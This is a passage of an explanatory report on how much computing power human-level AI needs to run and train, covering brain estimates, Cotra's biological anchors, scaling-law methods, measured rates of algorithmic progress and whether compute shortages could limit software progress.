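If the brain uses the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, then that much computing power is enough for human-level thought, but we can infer little about the minimum. Carlsmith compared this to a town working out how many bricks it needs for a bridge when the only similar bridge contains 100,000. That many bricks would be enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

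There are good reasons to expect a lower minimum. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head takes a great many spikes, but a computer does it in one FLOP. Evolution had to build the brain from slow, unreliable cells that fit inside a skull and run on food, and it could not redesign the brain from scratch. Current AI also provides some direct evidence. A language model does roughly two FLOP per parameter for each word or piece of a word it produces. A model that used 10^12 parameters for each piece would need about 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s to produce ten pieces a second, which is faster than people talk. Such models beat most people at some kinds of mental work and fail at others, so they don't show that 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s is enough for every kind.

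Christiano expected that, for at least some tasks, the brain uses most of its resources and is close to the most efficient design possible. If he is right, the brain figure may be near the minimum for a system that has to match people at every task, but it would be too high for one that has to do only some of their jobs.

The argument that the brain's amount of computing is enough also has a gap. The brain does not compute in FLOP, and something it does easily could take many operations in digital arithmetic. A circuit that represents numbers as electric currents can multiply two of them with four to eight transistors, while a digital circuit of similar precision uses about 3,000. If the brain relies on physical shortcuts like this, a digital copy could need more than 10^17 FLOP/s even though the brain itself is small and cool.

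Even if an efficient program exists, developers may not find it and may have to use one that needs 1,000 times more computation. The first human-level systems could therefore use more than the brain figure.

Engineers may also fail to match the brain's energy efficiency, though they may already have matched it, depending on how much computation the brain does. The fastest version of Nvidia's B200, a chip common in the AI data centres of 2026, reaches about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and uses 1,200 watts. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, it gets about 24 times as much computation from each joule as the chip does. At 10^17 FLOP/s it gets about 2,400 times as much, and at 10^13 the chip is already about four times as efficient as the brain.

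Poor efficiency makes a machine more expensive to run, but not impossible. If matching one brain takes 10^17 FLOP/s, the B200s needed draw about 48 kilowatts, and their electricity costs around $5 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. If it takes 10^21 FLOP/s, they draw 480 megawatts and the electricity costs $48,000 an hour, which hardly anyone would pay to replace one worker.

### How many brains a chip or a cluster could run

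According to *How to upload a mind in three not so easy steps*, 10^15 operations per second is comparable to a single high-end graphics processor of 2023. The B200 is rated at about 2.5 times that speed. The largest AI data centres of 2026 draw about a gigawatt, and a B200 takes roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling. A gigawatt can therefore power about 500,000 B200s, with a combined rating of 1.25 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

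| Estimate | FLOP/s per brain | Brains per B200 | Brains per 500,000 B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of Carlsmith's main range | 10^13 | 250 | 125 million |
| Middle | 10^15 | 2.5 | 1.25 million |
| High end | 10^17 | 1/40 | 12,500 |
| Ceiling from the brain's energy supply | 10^21 | 1/400,000 | 1.25 |

On paper, one data centre could supply even the computing power in the last row. Running a human-level system would be impossible today only if it needed more than about 10^21 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thought unlikely, or if it had to copy biological detail finer than spiking neurons. Simulating one brain at the roadmap's metabolite level would take 8,000 such data centres.

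The table uses rated speeds and ignores memory. A B200 holds about 1.9 × 10^11 bytes, so storing one byte for each of a brain's synapses would take about 500 to 5,000 chips, however little arithmetic the brain needed. Copies of a trained AI model can share one stored set of parameters, which is how companies serve many users at once. But brains change their synapses as they learn, and AI copies that learned this way would each need their own storage. The whole data centre would then hold only 100 to 1,000 of them.

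## How much computing it takes to train one

On most estimates of the brain's computing power, one large data centre could already run a human-level system. Estimates of the compute needed to train one range from 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP. The best-known attempt to narrow that range is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020). Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute developers would need to train transformative AI (TAI) with the methods of 2020. She defined TAI as AI powerful enough to speed up the growth of the world economy about tenfold, from roughly 3 percent a year to 30. Her estimates started from quantities in biology, which she called anchors, and she adjusted most of them for how engineers compare with nature.

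### The lifetime anchor

A person takes about 32 years, or 10^9 seconds, to grow from a baby into an adult at peak productivity. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, its total over that time is:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

A training run of 10^24 FLOP would use only ten times the compute that DeepMind used in 2019 to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Training AlphaStar cost about $1 million, so if 10^24 FLOP had been enough for transformative AI (TAI), somebody could have built it for about $10 million. Cotra doubted that every company would have missed that chance.

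Even if a lifetime is the right anchor, she expected engineers to need about 1,000 times more computation, or 10^27 FLOP. AI models learn from far more experience than people do. The language model GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person about 3,000 years to read, and AlphaStar had 400,000 years of play. Babies may also be born with a rough grasp of faces, objects and grammar, which a model has to learn or its designers have to build in. Paul Christiano also compared human inventions with their natural counterparts and found that the inventions typically cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more to make.

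Cotra then ruled out any requirement below the 10^23 FLOP used to train AlphaStar. She also lowered the probability of requirements up to 10^27 FLOP, because she reasoned that companies could have afforded training runs of that size. These changes raised her median for the lifetime anchor to about 10^28 FLOP.

### Neural-network anchors and the horizon length

She put more trust in a calculation that starts from the size of the finished model and works out how much practice it needs:

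training FLOP = F × H × D

F is the compute the model uses for each second of experience at human speed. H, the horizon length, is the number of seconds of experience in one training example, or roughly how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. D is the number of examples. Experiments with language models suggested that D grows slightly less than proportionally with the number of parameters, P. Cotra used D = 1,700 × P^0.8 in one worked example.

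That example was a model that could pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. People typically need several hours of play to get good at a new game, but Cotra assumed a horizon of one hour, so H is 3,600 seconds. She guessed that the model would have to be larger than a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's, with F at 10^11 FLOP per second and P at 3 × 10^9. D is then about 6.5 × 10^10, and the total is:

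10^11 × 3,600 × 6.5 × 10^10 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

At 2020 prices the run would have cost about $200 million. She thought this explained why nobody had trained such a model.

For TAI she set F at 10^16, ten times her central figure for the brain, because she expected 2020 designs to be less efficient than the brain. Neural networks at the time used between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter on each pass, and a model working at human speed needs between one pass every ten seconds and ten passes a second. From these figures she settled on about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

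H was her largest uncertainty. She considered anything from one second to several years plausible, so she split the range into three:

- a short horizon, with a median of 32 seconds, requires about 10^31 FLOP
- a medium horizon, with a median of 8.8 hours, requires about 3 × 10^34
- a long horizon, with a median of about one year, requires about 10^38

Much useful work seems to need only a short horizon. A model that answers customer service calls mostly has to produce sensible English, and training can correct it after every token. But Cotra thought TAI would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. The standard training method, which adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch of examples, is far less efficient, so developers would have to train a model to be a good learner, which researchers call meta-learning. Each example would then be a full attempt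 to master a new skill, which might take months. Natural selection had the same problem, since an animal's ability to learn showed its effects only over the animal's life.

People can get around this by rewarding behaviour they expect to bring good results later, as adults praise children for doing homework. A model might also learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together. OpenAI's system for the game Dota 2 beat professional players even though its horizon was about two minutes, far shorter than a game.

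Real training would mix horizons, and Cotra showed how much the mixture affects the computing required. Suppose a fraction q of the examples trains skills that take one second, the same fraction of the remainder trains skills that take ten seconds, and so on in tenfold steps up to 32 years. If q is 0.8, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If q is 0.2, it is 4.4 years, and the training run takes about 150,000 times as much computing. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* suggests estimating each phase of training separately, since a language model learns from text one token at a time but may need a longer horizon when people rate its answers. This is sensible, but the paper does not test it.

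### The genome anchor

The long-horizon estimate is so high partly because a brain-sized network has so many parameters. Evolution searched over genomes rather than setting each synapse, and the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes. If researchers could search a similarly small space, P would be about 7.5 × 10^8. With F at 10^16 and a horizon of around five years, Cotra's median estimate was 3 × 10^33 FLOP, enough for about two billion examples.

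She doubted that anyone knew how to do this. Ordinary networks use each parameter a few times on each pass, while a genome-like design would have to use each one millions of times. Mice have genomes of about the same size as ours, so the same reasoning gives a cost for the video game learner:

10^11 × 3,600 × 7.5 × 10^8 ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP

That would have cost less than $3 million in 2020. Researchers had tried to build such learners and failed, which she took as substantial evidence against the genome anchor.

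### The evolution anchor and her weights

The highest anchor is all the computation that animal brains have ever done. The first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. Nematodes, which are tiny worms, number about 10^21 at any time, and Cotra allowed each one 10^4 FLOP/s. She took them as typical of our ancestors, so evolution used:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

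Today's seven or eight billion humans add about as much computation as the worms do, but for nearly all of that time there were no humans.

The argument is that a blind search once produced human intelligence, so a search of the same size should be able to do it again. Cotra estimated a probability of about 90 percent that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough with 2020 methods. She divided that probability as follows.

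| Hypothesis | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome anchor | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution anchor | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | not estimated | 10% |

If you add the weights from the top, you reach half the total in the medium-horizon row. The weights are her own judgments, and *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* mainly criticizes the draft's "ecumenical" approach. But the high and low anchors largely cancel out. Six years after the forecast, Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) found that the forecast's dates barely change if you keep only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days.

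### Whether evolution is a fair guide

The evolution anchor matters most to whether a lack of compute could block advanced AI permanently, because it is meant to be an amount of compute that would almost certainly be enough. The estimate could be too high or too low.

Evolution wasted a great deal of computation as a search for intelligence. The number of worms depends on the food supply, not on how many the search needs, and an animal's survival depends heavily on luck, which makes natural selection noisy. By Cotra's figures, AlphaStar's whole training run used about as much computation as a hundredth of a second of evolution. If developers were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should be no more intelligent than the first jellyfish-like animals.

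Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom explained in their 2012 paper *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* why the anchor might be too low. People can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, so its evolution here tells us little about how often such a search succeeds. If it succeeds on one suitable planet in a million, every observer would still look back on a single successful history that took 10^41 FLOP, but somebody repeating the search would expect to need about a million attempts, or 10^47 FLOP.

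Other animals give partial reassurance. Octopuses and crows are good at solving problems, and their ancestors separated from ours roughly 600 million and 300 million years ago. Our existence doesn't depend on theirs, so the selection effect can't explain their intelligence. They suggest that evolving that level of intelligence is not a fluke, but not that the last steps to human intelligence are just as likely. Shulman and Bostrom also noted that some theories of how to reason from one's own existence cancel the correction altogether, because they favour worlds with many observers, and so worlds where intelligence evolves easily.

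The figure of 10^41 includes only brains, and a developer would also have to simulate the animals' surroundings. Cotra expected the environment to take much less computing than the model. That is reasonable for a large model, since a games console draws a convincing world with about 10^13 FLOP/s, 1 percent of her figure for a human brain. Her assumption is weaker for worms. If a worm's surroundings took even 10^7 FLOP/s to simulate, they would need 1,000 times as much computing as its brain, and the total would rise to 10^44. But a developer could start with larger animals and far fewer of them. It is hard to see how anyone could estimate the evolution anchor to within several orders of magnitude.

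### Cotra's revisions

Cotra combined the requirement with forecasts of spending, hardware and software, and in 2020 reached a median date of about 2050 for TAI. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved the median to about 2040, mainly because she had adopted a less demanding threshold for TAI. In 2020 she had pictured a system that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating most AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. Such a system could be smaller and might not need to learn new skills efficiently, so she gave more weight to short horizons. She also added a separate anchor for a language model scaled up to roughly brain size, with a horizon of about one second.

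One revision raised Cotra's estimate. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that training data should grow in proportion to the number of parameters, P, rather than to P^0.8, so a brain-sized model would need more data than Cotra had assumed. Readers of the *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* found this odd, because Hoffmann's result showed how to get better models from the same compute. It raised the estimate only because Cotra had fixed the model's size in advance by comparing it with the brain. If a smaller model trained on more data can do the same work, the result should lower the requirement.

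### Reading the requirement off scaling laws

Another method leaves the brain out. Matthew Barnett proposed it in *A proposed method for forecasting AI* (2023), and the research organisation Epoch AI built a forecast on it. He called it the direct approach. It relies on scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to experiments that relate a model's errors to its size and the amount of data. Hoffmann's team fitted this one:

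L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters, and D is now the number of tokens of training data. E is the error that would remain however large the model became, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are avoidable error, which measures how far the model's writing is from human writing.

An ideal judge, reading a text that might come from a person or the model, gathers evidence in proportion to the avoidable error. If that error is ε per token, in units of natural logarithms, the judge needs about 2.2/ε tokens to be 90 percent sure. Human judges are slower, and the median guess in Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* (2023) was 53 times slower. The remaining step is to decide how long the model has to go undetected. Epoch AI chose a range around the length of a scientific paper, with a middle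 value of about 21,000 tokens. The avoidable error must then fall to:

ε = 53 × 2.2 / 21,000 ≈ 0.0055

With the fitted scaling law, the cheapest combination of parameters and data that reaches this error takes roughly 10^34 FLOP.

This result is very sensitive to its inputs. With the fitted values of α and β, training compute grows as roughly the 6.5th power of 1/ε, so a tenfold error in any input to ε changes the result by a factor of about three million. The guess about human judges came from a poll of Epoch AI's own staff, with 15th and 85th percentiles of about 10 and 290. That range alone spans more than nine orders of magnitude in training compute.

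Epoch AI treated the result as a soft upper bound, since there may be ways to get good reasoning that take less computing than imitating human text. To allow for this, its researchers moved every estimate closer to 10^25 FLOP, about the size of the largest training run at the time, by shrinking the gap in orders of magnitude to five-sevenths of its original size. An estimate of 10^34 became about 3 × 10^31. When they added trends in spending, chips and algorithms, their model gave a 57 percent chance of TAI by 2030, though they did not present this as their considered view. Barnett's own central range was 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and he put a hard upper bound at about 10^40.

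The method assumes that a model whose papers pass for a scientist's can do what the scientist does. Critics replied that the scaling law came from internet text, that important papers are unlike earlier ones, and that science requires experiments as well as writing. Barnett largely agreed, but said he was trying to predict when models would reason reliably over long stretches, and that large economic effects might come later. His range overlaps Cotra's short- and medium-horizon estimates, but the overlap is weaker evidence than it looks because both methods extrapolate experiments on language models far beyond the sizes anyone had tried.

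### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought the biological approach was worthless. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he wrote imaginary conversations with forecasters, beginning with Moravec, whose 1988 book *Mind Children* projected that strong AI would arrive around 2010.

Yudkowsky argues that the compute a task needs depends on the method. AI developers will use a different method from the brain's, so the brain's consumption is almost no guide to theirs. As their understanding improves, the amount they need will fall, and nobody can say how far it will have fallen by the time they succeed. He added that Cotra's proposal would take about ten trillion times as much compute as the single brain that earlier forecasters had used. If estimates based on the brain can be corrected by that much, the brain doesn't constrain them very tightly.

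Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, answered in the Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that he accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard but thought the anchors still set useful bounds. If a crude method would work with 10^35 FLOP, discovering a better one can only make AI arrive sooner. Yudkowsky didn't really dispute the direction of the error, since he expected AI sooner than Cotra did, so his objection doesn't support the view that a shortage of compute will prevent AI. It does mean that the upper bound is only as good as the evidence that the crude method would work, which comes from scaling experiments, not from biology.

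Alexander concluded in 2026 that no new paradigm had replaced the one Cotra extrapolated, and that progress had come from larger computers and steadily better algorithms, as she assumed. He thought her dates were too late mainly because she underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. He also thought Yudkowsky had been right to expect AI earlier than her median, but so far not for the reason Yudkowsky emphasised.

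### The anchors against events

The largest training run with a published estimate is xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI put in 2025 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 500 times the lifetime anchor. It also exceeds the computation in a human lifetime throughout Carlsmith's main range for the brain, since the top of that range, 10^17 FLOP/s, adds up to 10^26 FLOP in 32 years. Grok 4 can't do everything an adult can, so current methods don't produce a human-level mind from a lifetime's worth of computation.

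Cotra's version of the lifetime hypothesis could still be right, because her median of 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP is 2 to 20 times larger than Grok 4's run. Even 10^24 FLOP may be enough for some method, since people learn with about that much, helped by whatever evolution built in. The genome is far too small to specify 10^14 synapses, so a large part of that help must be a good way of learning rather than stored knowledge. Developers might find a comparable way of learning.

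The higher anchors remain untested because nobody has trained a model on that scale. A failed run of 10^31 FLOP would count against the short-horizon estimate. Cotra's figures assume 2020 methods, so a fair comparison with newer models has to adjust for better algorithms. Alexander used a gain of about threefold a year, which makes Grok 4's run equivalent to roughly 10^29 FLOP of 2020-style training, about a hundredth of the short-horizon median.

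Alexander also thought that events had ruled out a horizon of seconds. He relied on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI systems can complete. These show that AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. But METR measures how long a task takes a person, while Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience in one training example. Developers now add long phases of practice on whole tasks, but they still do much of their training one token at a time. If models trained largely this way can complete work that takes people hours, long tasks may not need long-horizon training, which favours the lower of the neural-network estimates.

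## How better software lowers the requirement

When Scott Alexander compared Grok 4 with Cotra's anchors, he assumed that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given result by about a factor of three every year. Algorithmic efficiency triples when a result that took 10^24 FLOP one year takes a third as much the next. Effective compute is raw compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference date. It equals the compute that developers would have needed to get the same result with the methods available at that date.

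Gains in hardware, spending and efficiency multiply. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the yearly growth factors at 1.5 for computing per dollar, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms, and rounds their product, 11.25, down to 10. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives faster growth in raw compute, about fivefold a year for training leading language models. With threefold yearly gains in efficiency, effective compute would grow 15-fold a year.

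Suppose an AI system needs 10^30 FLOP to train with today's methods, and efficiency triples every year for ten years:

10^30 ÷ 3^10 = 10^30 ÷ 59,049 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP

Grok 4's training run was about 30 times larger than that. Even if no run ever used more raw compute than Grok 4's, the requirement would fall to that run's size in about seven years. If the largest runs also kept growing fivefold a year, they would reach the requirement in less than three years.

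The requirement depends heavily on how fast software improves. After ten years it is 10^27 FLOP if efficiency doubles every year, but 10^20 FLOP if efficiency improves tenfold every year, an amount a single H100 chip could supply in 28 hours at its rated speed. Published estimates include both rates.

### Measuring the rate

In an early measurement, Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI rebuilt 15 popular image-recognition programs in 2020 and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains why such results depend on the performance target. Progress looks small when an old program can reach the target with a little more compute, and enormous when the target is so hard that an old program might need almost unlimited compute to reach it.

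Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, avoided choosing one target. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with scores for how well each predicted text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an older research collection. They then took the scaling law that Hoffmann's team had fitted and assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra data, growing by a constant percentage each year:

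N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens, Y the year and Y₀ a reference year. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so efficiency grows at the rate a + b. In the best fit, efficiency doubled every 8.4 months, which is a factor of 2.7 a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.8 to 6.3). The commonly quoted "three times a year" comes from this estimate.

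The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. It also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given date, which is false. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at METR, argued that this assumption could bias the result badly, and that the true growth rate might be as low as a ninth of the estimate.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test results instead of text prediction. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, C, and related it to training compute, F:

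C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability rises when developers use the same methods with more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The team estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

The estimate of k is based on only 12 models, and a small change in k has a large effect on the yearly gain. The gain is 4 when k is estimated from the Llama 2 family alone and 20 when it is estimated from the Llama 3.1 family alone. The full range is 1 to 50.

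The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher. He grouped models released between 2023 and 2025 by their score on a widely used index. For each score, he drew a trend line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and nearly 60-fold a year in an average using weights he chose.

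Some individual lines are not credible. One fell 30,000-fold a year, partly because xAI's Grok 3 reached that score first, using a great deal of compute, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less. Without Grok 3, that line still fell more than 3,000-fold a year. When a critic suggested that Grok 3 and one of the Llama models drove the whole result, Scher removed both. The median stayed at 16 and the average fell to 44. His overall estimate was 20, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200. The critic still thought the method exaggerated progress, but predicted that the compute needed for one particular score would fall about 13-fold in the following year.

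Anson Ho, who worked on both the 2024 and the 2025 estimates, reviewed the evidence in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess was a tenfold gain a year for all of training, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50 times. He called the evidence "pretty shoddy" but thought it unlikely that several different methods would all show rapid progress by coincidence.

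### Why the estimates differ

Scher measured how quickly developers catch up with an existing result. Developers who are catching up can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's abilities and took 3 percent as much compute to train. But distillation does not help anyone build the first model at a new level, because no model at that level exists to copy.

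For that first model, the relevant rate is how much improved methods help at the frontier. This is harder to measure, because nobody has tested what the methods of 2012 would have achieved with the compute of 2023. Whether a shortage of compute could stop advanced AI from ever appearing depends on this frontier rate, so Scher's 16 to 60 is probably too high for that question.

Some of the apparent savings in training are offset by extra computing when the model is used. Reasoning models, which produce long chains of intermediate steps before answering, score far higher for the same training compute but use more compute on every question. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measures the cost of running models and finds that the price of reaching a given test score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. It attributes about threefold a year to algorithms, after limiting the comparison to open models to remove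 the effects of competition and subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a similar figure, 3.22-fold a year, for a test of graduate-level science questions, and notes that this is close to the rate for pre-training.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Compute to predict text equally well | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
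| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Compute for equal scores, from the most capable models | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI, 2025 | Smallest training run that matches an old score | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200 |
| *The Price of Progress*, 2025 | Cost of running a model, without hardware gains | 3 | not given |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Best guess for all of training | 10 | 2 to 50 |

Test scores can also rise faster than usefulness, because developers train for the tests. And better data may explain more of the gain than better algorithms do. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, should differ by a factor of about a million. Ho doubted that changes in design could account for nearly that much. He partly credited developers' replacement of raw web pages with filtered text and examples written by other models.

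### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Ho's other explanation was that some improvements help large models much more than small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 that the 2024 estimate implied. They trained small models with and without each of the main innovations. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but a model with all the innovations was only 7.9 times as efficient as the older design.

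The older design was the LSTM, which most language models used until the transformer replaced it after 2017. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The team extended the curves to the compute that notable models typically used by 2023, which was far less than the largest runs of that year, and could account for a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain came from the transformer and a better balance between parameters and data, which Hoffmann's team had recommended.

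That is a long extension, from experiments that used at most 10^18 FLOP to about 10^23. But if the result holds, it undermines the worked example. Cotra stated her requirements in terms of 2020 methods, which already included the transformer, so lowering them at the average rate for 2012 to 2023 counts the transformer, the largest gain of the period, twice. The newer estimates mostly compare transformers with other transformers and still show large gains, so progress did not stop in 2020, but less of it may have come from new algorithms.

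### How far software could go

The efficiency gains must end somewhere. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that software could raise effective compute by about 12 more orders of magnitude, in addition to separate gains from chips and energy. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, calls it a rough research note. It reaches the figure in four steps:

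1. A human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 FLOP.
2. GPT-6, which did not exist in March 2025, would take 10^29 FLOP to train, if it exceeded GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 had exceeded GPT-2.
3. If GPT-6 got as much use out of each operation as a brain does, it would have needed 100,000 times as much compute to learn. Software therefore has at least five orders of magnitude left to gain.
4. The brain is not the best possible learner. People spend little of their lives studying, much of what they see and hear teaches them little, and evolution had to work within the limits of biology. Better data and better designs could add another 4 to 10 orders, which gives 9 to 15 in total, with a midpoint of 12.

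The figure in step 2 is a guess, and the answer depends on it. If we start from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP instead, the gap to a human lifetime is 2.7 orders of magnitude, not five. Step 1 depends on the speed of the brain, and Carlsmith's main range puts a lifetime between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP, which could move the answer by two orders of magnitude either way.

Step 4 is the most doubtful, because its contribution of up to ten orders of magnitude is not based on any measurement. Taking 12 orders from 10^29 leaves 10^17 FLOP, which a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would use in 100 seconds. By the formula 6 × N × D, that is enough to train a model of 100 million parameters on about 170 million tokens, or less than two years of reading for a person. It is hard to believe that such a small model could learn everything an adult can do. Part of the gain may instead be in capability. With far better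 teaching, a learner the size of a brain might become much more capable than a person, but that would not reduce the computation needed for human-level AI.

The five orders of magnitude in step 3 have better support, since people learn with about 10^24 FLOP. If software efficiency tripled every year, it would gain five orders of magnitude in about ten and a half years and 12 in about 25.

### Whether software progress needs more compute

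All of this assumes that software keeps improving whatever happens to hardware, but a shortage of computing power could also slow software progress, because researchers have to test their ideas on computers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. Small experiments are often not enough. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many improvements look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

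Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treat better algorithms as the product of research effort, which combines human researchers, experiments and AI systems that do research. They measure growth in effort by weighting the growth of each input by its share of spending. Staff and chips have each roughly tripled every year, and so has efficiency on the 2024 estimate. The paper therefore assumes that efficiency grows about as fast as effort in the long run.

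This allows a rough calculation of the effect of a hardware freeze. By one estimate, researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If staff kept tripling every year while compute stayed constant, effort would grow by a factor of 3^(1/3), or 1.44, a year. Over ten years, efficiency would rise 39-fold instead of 59,000-fold. A requirement of 10^30 FLOP would fall only to 2.6 × 10^28, which is still 50 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

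Even that is optimistic, since no company can triple its staff ten times. If total effort stayed at last year's level, each doubling of efficiency would take as much research as everyone had done up to then, and efficiency would rise roughly eightfold in ten years.

The calculation assumes that researchers can partly make up for missing compute. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) by looking at how AI companies divided their spending as prices changed. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if one input cannot replace the other and above one if it can do so easily. The estimate was 2.58 when they treated compute as the input, but −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero, when they instead used experiments at the scale of the latest models.

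Both results come from the same spending data. Companies shifted their budgets from wages towards compute as compute became cheaper, which looks like substitution. But models grew so fast that a full-scale experiment became more expensive relative to wages, and companies kept paying for them. Which estimate is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from smaller experiments, which the spending data cannot show.

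The scale effect that Gundlach's team found is a second way that software could depend on compute. If the best new methods help only in larger runs, they are of little use to someone without the compute for those runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed, better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T. But they suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected to have large runs, and would have looked for other methods if their compute had been fixed.

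Comparisons across developers also suggest that compute has contributed more than algorithms. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most progress at the frontier to a nearly 5,000-fold increase in training compute, compared with only a 7.5-fold gain from methods that all developers shared. It predicts that frontier progress will slow if developers have to rely more on algorithms. It also finds that developers differ by up to 61 times in the compute they need for the same capability, so less efficient developers could improve a great deal by copying the most efficient ones.

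GPT-5 is the clearest evidence on the other side. OpenAI used less compute to train it than to train GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the phases of training after pre-training, according to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. GPT-5 still scored 0.56 points higher on the 2025 capability scale, about a year's normal progress. So capability can rise for a while without larger training runs. The comparison does not show what would happen if computing power for experiments stopped growing too, because the world's stock of AI chips was still roughly tripling every year.

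AI systems might eventually replace the missing researchers. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that software progress would speed itself up, with no growth in compute or staff, if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capability index made research at least 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speed-up over a period in which its models gained 16 points, or about 9 percent a point. Cunningham and colleagues thought the fourfold figure was probably too high, but that the benefit per point was rising. Hardware would also limit AI systems doing research, since they run on the same chips that experiments need. Ho gave about a 15 percent chance that automating AI research would bring five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year.

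## Tasks whose computing needs grow exponentially

Carlsmith and Cotra each estimated required compute as a fixed quantity, which a large enough computer will eventually reach. Some tasks have no fixed quantity, because the computing they need multiplies every time the task gets slightly longer. For example, a program that finds the best sequence of steps by trying them all, with 10 choices at each step, needs 10 evaluations for one step, 100 for two steps and 10^n for n steps. Computer scientists call this combinatorial explosion.

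A computer that makes 10^18 evaluations a second makes about 8.6 × 10^22 in a day, enough to try every sequence of 22 steps with ten options at each step. A computer a million times faster could search only six steps further, to 28. If computing power grew fivefold a year, about as fast as the compute used to train leading language models, a computer could search about seven more steps in a day with each decade of growth. It would take more than a century before a computer could search every sequence of 100 steps in a day.

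### Bremermann's bound on brute force

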